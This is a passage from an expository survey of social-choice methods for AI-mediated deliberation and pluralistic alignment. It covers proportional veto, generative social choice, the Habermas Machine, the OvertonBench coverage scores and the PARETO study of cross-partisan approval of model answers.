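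They suggest using a language model that seems politically neutral, such as one without the later stages of training. The results for conservative voters are a reason to be cautious about using ordinary chatbots, because what they produce as a middle position can be far from what the voters consider the middle.

They also suggest drawing a random member of the population and writing a statement from that person's perspective. This gives each camp a weight equal to its size, which can bring back majority rule. If everyone in the 60/40 example wrote their favorite, statement a would have 60% of the weight, b 40% and c none. Camp A would block b and c, while camp B could block nothing. Chooi and colleagues prove a related result for weights based on how much people value each statement. If one statement is the first choice of a clear majority and accounts for more than half of the total value,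 it is the only one not blocked.

Their experiments used this second kind of source, but the prompt asked each persona for a "bridging statement" that would aim for common ground. The 100 statements were therefore mostly attempts at compromise, which probably helps explain why so many had a critical ε near zero. Asking for people's own positions would have changed the weights and might have changed the winners. An organizer could at least check whether the same statement survives with several prompts and models.

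### Approval votes instead of rankings

The veto core requires rankings, but Polis and similar platforms collect approvals. Turning approvals into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily can select a candidate nobody approves. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with four candidates, a, b, c and d, and three voters, who approve b and c, b and d, and c and d respectively. Each voter vetoes the candidate they rank last. If the tie-breaking ranks candidate a in third place on every ballot, the vetoes eliminate b, c and d, and a wins.

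Their alternative gives more protection to people who approve more options. If everyone in a group approves at least a share *s* of the options, and the group has more than 1 − *s* of the people, at least one member must approve the winner, even if the members have no approved options in common. Halpern and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than this, and they construct one that achieves it for every *s* at once. In the chatbot example, suppose everyone approves their top two of the three options. Any group with more than a third of the people then has this guarantee. Camp B can rule out *a* with 40% of the people but not with 30%, as in the version with rankings. Plain approval voting gives the guarantee only to groups larger than 60%.

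Blair and colleagues began their work on bridging with this idea but found that it didn't suit deliberation platforms. For every statement on a platform, someone could submit its opposite. If people submit all the opposites, a consistent person approves exactly half of the statements, whatever their views. The guarantee then covers only groups with more than half of the people, so camp B would have no protection even with 40%.

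## Group statements written by language models

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to produce a single text that everyone in a group can endorse. It combines language models with the Schulze rule. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Generative social choice instead aims to produce a slate of statements, each representing a different part of the population, and these statements may contradict one another.

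### Drafting, voting and revising

For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a group of about five people goes through these steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. One language model drafts many candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings to select a few statements for the group to see. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
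5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The drafting model writes new candidates from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the group votes again in the same way.

The process takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other. The Schulze voting method prevents near-identical candidate statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all of them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predicted election did more to win people's endorsement than any other part of the system.

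To compare the machine with people, the 2024 team added a human mediator to each of 75 groups, who wrote competing statements and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for the fact that the machine's were longer. But the mediators were not professionals, and the comparison did not include revisions in response to critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

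In three further experiments with 1,692 people in total, group members preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favored a text they had put more effort into, so another set of groups ranked revisions that the machine wrote with and without the critiques. These groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

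Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so an 80/20 split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one experiment the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

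Some of this convergence came from people joining the larger side. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The machine does not check facts, so people could converge on a mistake. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population heard no expert testimony. Opinion in the assembly moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

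### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how far the group statements reflected each side. They used a text encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to place opinions and group statements on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority weight is 0 if a statement sits at the majority's position and 1 if it sits at the minority's. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In the researchers' explanation, the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects in its critiques, and the revision moves toward the minority.

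These weights are averages over many groups, so the weight could differ widely from group to group. If half of the groups had received a statement with a minority weight of 0 and the other half one with a weight of 0.58, the average would still have been 0.29. The measure is also rough, because an opinion's place on the line explains only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed. A statement can also be at the right point on the line without the minority approving of it.

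The Schulze rule can produce a one-sided result. In the 60/40 example about erotic fiction, it would select camp A's favorite, because that option wins every head-to-head vote. When the three options have equal weight, the compromise is the only one in the proportional veto core.

Most candidate statements in the experiments were probably compromises already, because the researchers had trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants rated highly. If so, the minority's influence depended more on the drafting than on the vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* acknowledges that the system had no special mechanism for producing diverse candidates, beyond avoiding exact duplicates, and that designing for fairness is unlikely to guarantee it in any formal sense. It also notes that the voting rule is easy to change, for example to give minorities more say.

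Changing the rule for combining the predicted rankings would not correct errors in the rankings themselves. If the reward model predicts some people's rankings less accurately, perhaps because they write in non-standard English, those people lose influence over which statements the group sees.

### Objections to aiming for consensus

Several critics think the system rests on a misreading of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, argues that generating consensus artificially raises problems about the nature of the agreement. According to Zaghouani's (2026) summary of the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design "narrows the realm of the political" and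 gives people a secondary role. Members write, rank and criticize, but nobody has to answer another member's reasons.

The experiments can't settle this dispute, because the people in the control group didn't argue with each other either. The eight-point gain is relative to silently reading other people's opinions, and a discussion might have done better or worse.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is a reasonable defense of the texts, but it makes the endorsement figures harder to interpret, since a high rating could mean that members agree on the issue or only on what divides them.

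*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that maximizing endorsement in a large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and combining those statements in stages. People could check each stage more easily than one enormous summary. However, if three people at every table shared a minority view, they could be outvoted at all 100 tables, and their view might be missing from every statement that reaches the next stage.

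In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public platform on which AI agents write opinions for their users, propose group statements and rank them, and the winner is again chosen by the Schulze method. They compared ten ways of producing a single statement in ten deliberations, using language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something they could act on.

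The agents' opinions were more alike when the agents worked from a general profile of their user than when they had interviewed the user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Apparent agreement among such agents may therefore come partly from the language models.

### Writing a slate

*Generative Social Choice* separates what a procedure would guarantee with a perfect language model from how well a real model performs. The procedure uses two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* should return how a given person would rate a given statement. A *generative query* takes a set of people and a number *r*, and should return the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible.

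The choice of *r* determines whether the query favors bridging. Suppose all 100 people would give the first of two statements a 4 out of 6, while 20 people would give the second a 5 and the other 80 would give it a 0. With *r* = 100, the query returns the first statement, because its lowest rating is 4 and the second's is 0. With *r* = 20, it returns the second, because its 20th-highest rating is 5 and the first's is 4.

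Fish and colleagues use *r* = 20 to write five statements for 100 people. The procedure finds the best statement for that *r*, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

With perfect queries, the result satisfies balanced JR: if a group is large enough for a place and all its members would rate some missing statement at or above a given level, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate at or above that level. To see why, suppose that 20 people would all rate a missing statement at least 5. All 20 were still available at the start of the first round in which the procedure set any of them aside, so the missing statement's 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The statement that the procedure chose did at least as well, so everyone assigned to it in that round rated it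 at least 5. That includes at least one of the 20.

The prompt for a generative query has to describe everyone in the set, but language models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each prompt could cover at most 16 of the 100 people, no procedure could guarantee balanced JR, however many prompts it used. The proof relies on an extreme case in which every small set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure, random samples of participants are enough, and the samples don't have to grow with the population.

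### The abortion trial

Fish and colleagues tested the procedure in August 2024 with GPT-4o. They asked 100 US residents to give their views on abortion and to rate how well each of five example statements captured those views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

For the discriminative query, the model read a person's answers and their ratings of four of the examples, then predicted their rating of the fifth. Its average error was 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, and it did about as well when the two ratings came from different people judging the same statement. So it was predicting individual opinions and not just which statements were popular.

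The generative query was harder because GPT-4o could write a good statement for a group of like-minded people but struggled to find such a group. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to find several groups, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five resulting statements clearly favored abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship and making it less common through means other than the law.

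The researchers then recruited another 100 US residents to rate the statements, and matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 54 said their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one gave a rating below "well", the middle of the scale. The average rating was 5.31.

A much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements, the average rating was 5.15, and 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The slates differed more clearly in how many people preferred the same statement from the other slate. With the simple slate, as many as nine people would have rated one such statement "exceptionally" and their own lower. With the full procedure's slate, the largest such group was five people, who preferred a statement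 calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. Neither group reached the 20 people needed for a valid complaint, though the test considered only the statements on the two slates.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on the finished slate and on one another's statements. Organizers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint. This safeguard would work even if the language model had made serious errors.

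### A limit on words and room for error

With a fixed number of statements, organizers have to decide in advance how many opinions to distinguish, and the statements can be of any length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) limits the total number of words instead. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two words, so a statement of 40 words needs 20 supporters.

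The PROSE system starts by looking for statements that people would give the highest rating. It tries statements of different lengths, and longer ones need more supporters. Whenever a statement has enough, PROSE adds it and sets those supporters aside. When it finds no more, it lowers the required rating by one level and continues. The number of statements depends on how opinions divide.

PROSE also has a guarantee that allows for mistakes by the language model. Four numbers describe the mistakes:

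- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how many rating levels the generative query may fall short.
- γ is the fraction of the best possible number of supporters that the query is sure to find.
- μ is the fraction of the allowed length that it effectively searches, since GPT-4o often writes less than it may.

A group then has a valid complaint only if it is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and everyone in it would rate the missing statement more than 2β + δ levels above their own. For example, if β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1, the group must be at least 25% larger than usual and the gap must be more than two levels. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method can improve on 2β + δ.

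This guarantee weakens quickly because β is the largest error rather than the average. If some predictions on a six-level scale were wrong by two levels, the guarantee would cover only people who rate the missing statement 6 and their own statement 1. But in simulations with deliberately inaccurate queries, the slates did much better than the proven limits.

The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's comments from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o, using a separate prompt, estimated how each person would rate their assigned statement on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the average rating, followed by the share of 100 sampled statements that would have given some group a valid complaint.

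| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| One statement per cluster of people | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
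| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

PROSE had the highest average rating and the fewest complaints on every dataset. The difference in ratings was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and both exceptions concerned the obesity drug. The version limited to five statements did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long, probably because five statements could not cover all the opinions. But between 5% and 19% of the sampled statements still revealed a complaint against PROSE. No people rated these slates, so the results depend on GPT-4o's estimates of what people would have thought.

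### Fairness token by token

Blair and Larson argue that both the Habermas Machine and generative social choice leave too much to the drafting model, which decides how to carry out a request for a fair text. Their method instead applies a fairness rule while writing the text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model prompted with a person's opinion stands in for that person. The method assumes that the person supports a possible next token more when the model gives it a higher probability.

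If choosing a statement by lottery is acceptable, applying the product rule to every complete statement that the tokens can form guarantees a lottery in the ex-ante core. This lottery can then be converted into probabilities for each next token. For example, if the statements that begin with a certain phrase have a total probability of 0.8, and those that continue it with "refuse" have a total of 0.2, the next token after that phrase is "refuse" with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Sampling every token this way reproduces the original lottery exactly.

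The number of possible statements is a serious obstacle. Even with just two choices for each token, a 50-token text has about a quadrillion possible versions. Blair and Larson suggest choosing several tokens at a time to reduce this number, but the guarantee then applies only to the remaining statements. Blair and Larson prove that the result can be arbitrarily worse if the statements people would have liked most are left out. They confirmed the guarantee on an artificial example with three choices at each of four steps, or only 81 possible texts.

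For a single statement, the goal is to find the text with the highest score for the least satisfied person. Choosing the best token at each step tends to produce noncommittal writing, because a token that commits the text to a position will displease someone. One method therefore looks four tokens ahead, so it can choose a controversial opening if a suitable qualification follows. Another method, beam search, keeps the four most promising partial texts at each step.

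The comparison of these methods used three questions from the Habermas Machine data. Each statement's score was the highest perplexity among the individual people's models, where lower perplexity means that a model assigns the text a higher probability. Beam search averaged 2.87, looking ahead 4.18, the best of four ordinary drafts 6.35, a version of the Habermas Machine based on the same small Llama model 9.67, and the original Habermas Machine 15.69.

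This is weak evidence that people would prefer the new statements, because beam search selected texts by the same measure the researchers used to judge them. A different model wrote the original machine's statements, which could have lowered the likelihood Llama gave them, regardless of their content. When Blair and Larson compared the likelihood of statements about abortion with 42 people's ratings, they found a positive but fairly low correlation. A predictable sentence can have a high likelihood even if the person disagrees with it.

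An ordinary language model still influences the statements under this approach, because it proposes the tokens from which the fairness rule chooses. The approach has no formal guarantee for single statements. The paper recommends treating the texts as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

### One agreed text or five conflicting ones

The five abortion statements roughly show how opinion is distributed. Three of the five (60%) favor abortion rights, which is close to the 63% of US residents who told the Pew Research Center that abortion should be legal in all or most cases. A single agreed text would not show this, because an evenly divided population and one divided 80/20 might accept the same wording.

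The agreed text shows what people with different views can accept together, which is hard to learn from the slate. The procedure writes each statement for 20 people without taking into account what the other 80 think of it. A reader can't tell whether people on either side of the abortion debate would support the nonlegal measures in the middle statement. Publishing everyone's ratings of all five statements would help, but it wouldn't show whether people would accept a compromise that nobody has written.

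A single statement may also fail to replace individual opinions, even when the group endorses it. Participants said that the final group statement best expressed their current view after two thirds of the discussions with the Habermas Machine, and chose their own original opinion after the other third. A slate can include some of these remaining differences, but only if enough people share them. The five people who wanted abortion to be a crime in all cases were too few to claim one of five statements, but they could have claimed eight words if the slate had a limit of 160 words for 100 people.

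Zaghouani proposes that each draft of a group statement reflect the main groups of opinions, include at least one criticism from a minority, and name the value conflicts that remain. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Readers would see where participants agreed and where they still disagreed, but a sentence about a remaining conflict would not show how many people were on each side.

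## Measuring coverage and cross-group approval of model answers

Researchers compare a model's answers with people's opinions in three ways. They can check whether the model gives each opinion as often as people hold it, whether people with each viewpoint feel that an answer represents them, or whether people on opposing sides approve of the same answer. Matching frequencies is closest to proportional representation, and approval by opposing sides is a form of bridging. Representing every viewpoint differs from both because it can count a rare view as much as a common one and doesn't require anyone to accept the whole answer.

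### Matching survey results

The older approach gives a model multiple-choice survey questions and compares its answers with a population's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes the goal as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

so the probability that the model gives answer y to question x should be close to the share of people in group g who give that answer. A match for the whole population can hide large errors about the groups within it. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still chooses A half the time overall, which is a perfect match.

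In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has argued that the distribution of public opinion is itself neutral. Multiple-choice tests also don't show how a model answers open questions. Newer measures are therefore based on people's ratings of written answers.

### The OvertonScore

The Overton window is the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, use W(x) for the set of reasonable answers to a question x, and define a model's coverage of the question as the share of these viewpoints that its answer represents:

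Coverage(M, x) = (number of viewpoints in W(x) that the answer represents) / |W(x)|

The OvertonScore is the model's average coverage over all questions. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. For example, suppose opinion on a question falls into three clusters, with 60%, 30% and 10% of people. An answer that represents the two larger clusters has a coverage of 2/3 and a weighted coverage of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

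The table compares four ways a model could answer this question many times. It assumes that an answer stating a single view represents only the people who hold that view.

| What the model does | Share of answers that would have to change to match opinion | Average coverage | Average weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the largest cluster's view | 40% | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| States the three views 60%, 30% and 10% of the time | 0% | 1/3 | 0.46 |
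| Always represents the two larger clusters | not defined | 2/3 | 0.90 |
| Always represents all three | not defined | 1 | 1.00 |

A model that matches the distribution of opinion exactly still leaves two of the three clusters out of each answer. Its weighted coverage averages 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, which is lower than the 0.6 it would get by always stating the majority's view.

### Eight models and 60 questions

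Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark, OvertonBench, from a survey of 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population. Fifteen of its 60 questions are political, on topics such as gun control and mass deportations. The other 45 concern values in everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

For each of three questions, participants wrote a short opinion, rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 on how well they represented the participant's perspective, and voted on at least ten opinions written by others. An adapted version of Polis's clustering method used these votes to group participants into clusters with similar viewpoints. An answer covers a cluster if the cluster's members give it an average rating of at least 4. An answer can miss this threshold even when most members feel represented. If six people in a cluster rate an answer 5 and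 the other four rate it 2, the average is 3.8, so the answer doesn't cover the cluster.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3, and only Gemma's differed significantly from the average. Even if a cluster counted as covered whenever any of the eight models' answers satisfied it, the score would be only 0.687. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

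The ranking depended heavily on the topic. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and seventh on the others.

The weighted scores were higher, averaging 0.48, but an answer that satisfied only the largest cluster on each question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. On gun control, 61% of participants belonged to a single cluster that wanted stricter laws, yet seven of the eight models covered none of the six clusters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, which makes it harder to reach an average of 4 in a large cluster.

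The unweighted score has the opposite weakness, because it counts every cluster equally and many of them are tiny. About 60 people answered each question, but the algorithm found an average of 9.6 clusters on the political questions and 19 on a question about firing government workers. On universal basic income, three models covered only one of the six clusters, which contained a single person (1.7% of the participants). Each model scored 1/6, the same as if it had covered only the largest cluster. This fits poorly with the benchmark's starting definition of a reasonable answer, which requires either suggestive evidence or agreement from a significant part of the population.

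People approved 85% of the opinions written by members of their own cluster and 49% of those written by people outside it, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues present as evidence that the clusters are meaningful. But the algorithm formed the clusters from these same votes, so some difference was bound to appear.

### Predicting the ratings

A new survey for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings for the political questions. For each prediction, they gave it the participant's written opinion and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings, so the language model added little.

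The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted OvertonScores. That figure comes from a test in which the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predicted ones and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. It is this low mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by predicted score but seventh by human score. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68.

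Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down candidate models before people rate the finalists. It may be good enough for that, since three of its top four models were also in the human top four. But it does not reliably show which of two similar models represents people better.

### When an answer includes other people's views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several perspectives in one answer. They raise the more basic objection that the benchmark's judge estimates whether a person would feel that the *whole* answer represents their view, which often favors an answer that takes one side.

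The threshold of 4 makes this worse. In the earlier example with clusters of 60%, 30% and 10%, a one-sided answer might get an average rating of 4.5 from the largest cluster and 1.5 from the other two, which gives it a coverage of 1/3. An answer that explains all three views might get 3.8 from everyone. People would rate it higher on average, but its coverage would be 0.

Fu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions so that it checks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion. By this standard, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 when told to cover several perspectives, and their own best model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 0.428. These scores aren't comparable with those from the human survey, because a language model produced all of the ratings and, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, the new instructions measure something different.

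The same problem probably affects human ratings. Stray and colleagues asked people how much they agreed that an answer "includes my view". People gave their highest ratings to answers that argued only for their side, and lower ratings to answers that gave each side a paragraph. So even a question about inclusion seems to partly measure whether people agree with the answer.

Stray and colleagues also object that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even if the answer becomes tedious or one group's view puts another group off. This is true of the formal definition but not of the score as OvertonBench measures it, because an added perspective can lower another cluster's average to below 4. The worry about length is justified when a developer trains a model on a direct count of perspectives. Fu and colleagues found that when they rewarded coverage without rewarding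 distinct perspectives, the model's answers kept getting longer.

Another option is to measure coverage without asking people how they feel about an answer. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes the PluralEval benchmark, which extracts opinions from real online discussions, clusters them, and has a language model check which clusters an answer expresses. An answer that expresses every cluster gets full credit, but the benchmark can't show whether people would recognize the answer's version of their opinion as their own.

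### Maximum equal approval

Measures of approval across sides come from a debate about political neutrality. *Position* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality in AI is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a definition that surveys can test. Under this definition, a model's answer on a controversial topic should have the same approval rate on each side, and that rate should be as high as possible. People count as approving if they would say the answer fairly includes their perspective.

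Stray based this definition on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which asks editors to write text that the parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their views. Under the definition, a neutral answer can still change people's minds. Stray argues that a model with no effect on opinion would have to hide good arguments.

Stray and colleagues later made the definition exact. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answer with *maximum equal approval* is the one on the frontier that minimizes an imbalance function f(s₁, s₂). They consider three such functions:

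- the difference, |s₁ − s₂|
- the ratio, |log(s₁/s₂)|
- the negative of the lower approval, −min(s₁, s₂)

If the frontier is continuous and each side prefers some of the possible answers, the frontier contains exactly one point where s₁ = s₂, and all three functions select it. The last function amounts to maximizing minimum group approval, so in this ideal case the definition agrees with Remesh's score. With only a few answers, the functions can select different ones. For example, if one answer has approvals of 0.60 and 0.80 and another has 0.75 and 0.58, the second has the smaller difference but the first has the higher minimum.

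The frontier is meant to exclude answers that both sides rate equally low. For example, a refusal that both sides rate 0.2 is not on the frontier if another answer would get 0.6 from each.

Like Remesh's score, the definition ignores the size of each side. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities, which often have less power, though they note that a different f could make approval depend on each side's size. To decide which positions count as sides, they suggest a clustering method based on justified representation. This would use proportional representation to decide whose approval matters and bridging to choose the answer.

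Stray and colleagues also expect the criterion to favor accurate answers, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They have not tested this, and the criterion, like Community Notes, can't catch a false claim that both sides believe.

### The PARETO study

To see whether such answers exist, Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 people in the United States and collected 208,152 ratings, which they published as the PARETO dataset. They chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they used one standard survey question to divide participants into two sides, so a Republican who approves of labor unions was on the more liberal side of that issue. Dividing participants separately on each issue matters because most held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

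The prompts came from Reddit. Each issue had ten, ranging from neutral questions to ones strongly charged in either direction. The researchers collected eight answers of up to about 150 words for each prompt, 1,600 in all, of four types:

- *Default* answers from five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick), with no instructions about viewpoint.
- An answer by GPT-5.4 arguing *for* the policy.
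- An answer by GPT-5.4 arguing *against* it.
- A *balanced* answer by GPT-5.4, with an opening, a short paragraph for each side, and a closing that describes the trade-offs without choosing.

Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about it. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Ratings are scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with 0.5 for "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 for "agree". A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating a little below "agree", not the share of people who approved.

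| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Issues where it is on the frontier | Issues where it has maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
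| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

For balanced answers, the average difference in approval between the two sides was under 5%. Giving each side equal space didn't guarantee this, since one side might have trusted AI less or found its own arguments poorly made. Compared with one-sided answers, approval of balanced answers fell from 0.74 to 0.68 on the conservative side and from 0.75 to 0.69 on the liberal side, a drop of less than 10% for each. When people rated whether the answer was fair, the drop was at most 2%.

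Balanced answers did much worse on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers on abortion than for answers on their side, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Weaker arguments for one side could also have contributed.

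Overall, liberals approved of the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT. The direction of the gap varied by issue, and most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech. Instructions had a large effect on approval. GPT's balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than its defaults with conservatives and 0.03 lower with liberals.

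Grok's default answers did better with liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and with conservatives on others, such as deportation. These leans mostly cancel out in its averages of 0.60 and 0.61, which look as even as those of the balanced answers. When the researchers averaged the scores from the less favorable side on each issue, Grok scored 0.56 and the balanced answers 0.67.

These results describe types of answers better than individual answers. Each of the 1,600 answers had about 19 raters, or fewer than ten per side on average, which is too few to find the best answer to a particular prompt. The figures for each issue therefore combine the ten answers of each type. On every issue, at least one type of answer had approval above 0.60 on both sides. Stray warned in 2025 that on the most heated questions, the best possible answer might win approval from only 20% of each side. The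 best type of answer did better than that on all 20 issues, though the study covered only one country and the two measures of approval differ.

### Coverage and perceived slant

A third way to assess neutrality is to ask which party an answer seems to favor. For Model Slant, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had people compare pairs of answers and judge their political slant, with scores closer to 0 meaning more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these scores with their own for the seven models and 15 questions that appear in both studies. All seven models leaned toward the Democrats, and those with higher coverage tended to lean further (correlation −0.41).

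Seven models are far too few to establish such a relationship. With seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval around −0.41 runs from roughly −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship, none, or a moderate positive one. o4-mini alone may also account for much of the result, because it had by far the highest coverage and ranked as the second most slanted model in the Model Slant study.

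Even so, *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites the correlation as proof that pluralism means more than giving safe, centrist answers. A poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues presents it as a trade-off between pluralism and neutrality. A trade-off would mean that a model's answers become less neutral when they cover more viewpoints, but comparing models from different companies can't show this because the models differ in many other ways.

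Simple cases are enough to show that coverage and neutrality are different. A refusal favors neither party and represents nobody. In an example from the poster, 49 people want strict limits on carbon emissions, 8 want no limits, and 3 want regulation that takes account of the economy. Llama 4 Maverick recommended "a balanced approach", and only the group of three felt represented. The answer took a middle position instead of describing the positions on either side.

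PARETO offers some evidence that an answer can do well on both coverage and cross-group approval. The two sides' approval of the balanced answers was nearly equal, and people on both sides gave these answers average ratings above 0.60 for including their view. But PARETO divides each issue into only two sides. An answer with one paragraph for each side could leave out most of the nine or ten clusters that OvertonBench typically finds on a political question.

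### Approval without agreement

The two sides in PARETO approved of the same answers about abortion while disagreeing about whether abortion should be legal. People can say yes to Stray's original question, "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", even if the text isn't the one they want. Participants in the 2026 study were asked more simply whether they approved, but they were still judging an answer rather than voting on a policy.

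The researchers had a language model classify people's written comments on the answers they liked. People most often liked balanced answers for their respectful, neutral tone, and default and one-sided answers for their clear, concise writing. Answers that argued entirely for the other side still scored 0.47 and 0.48, close to the middle of the scale, so people apparently gave some credit to answers whose conclusions they rejected.

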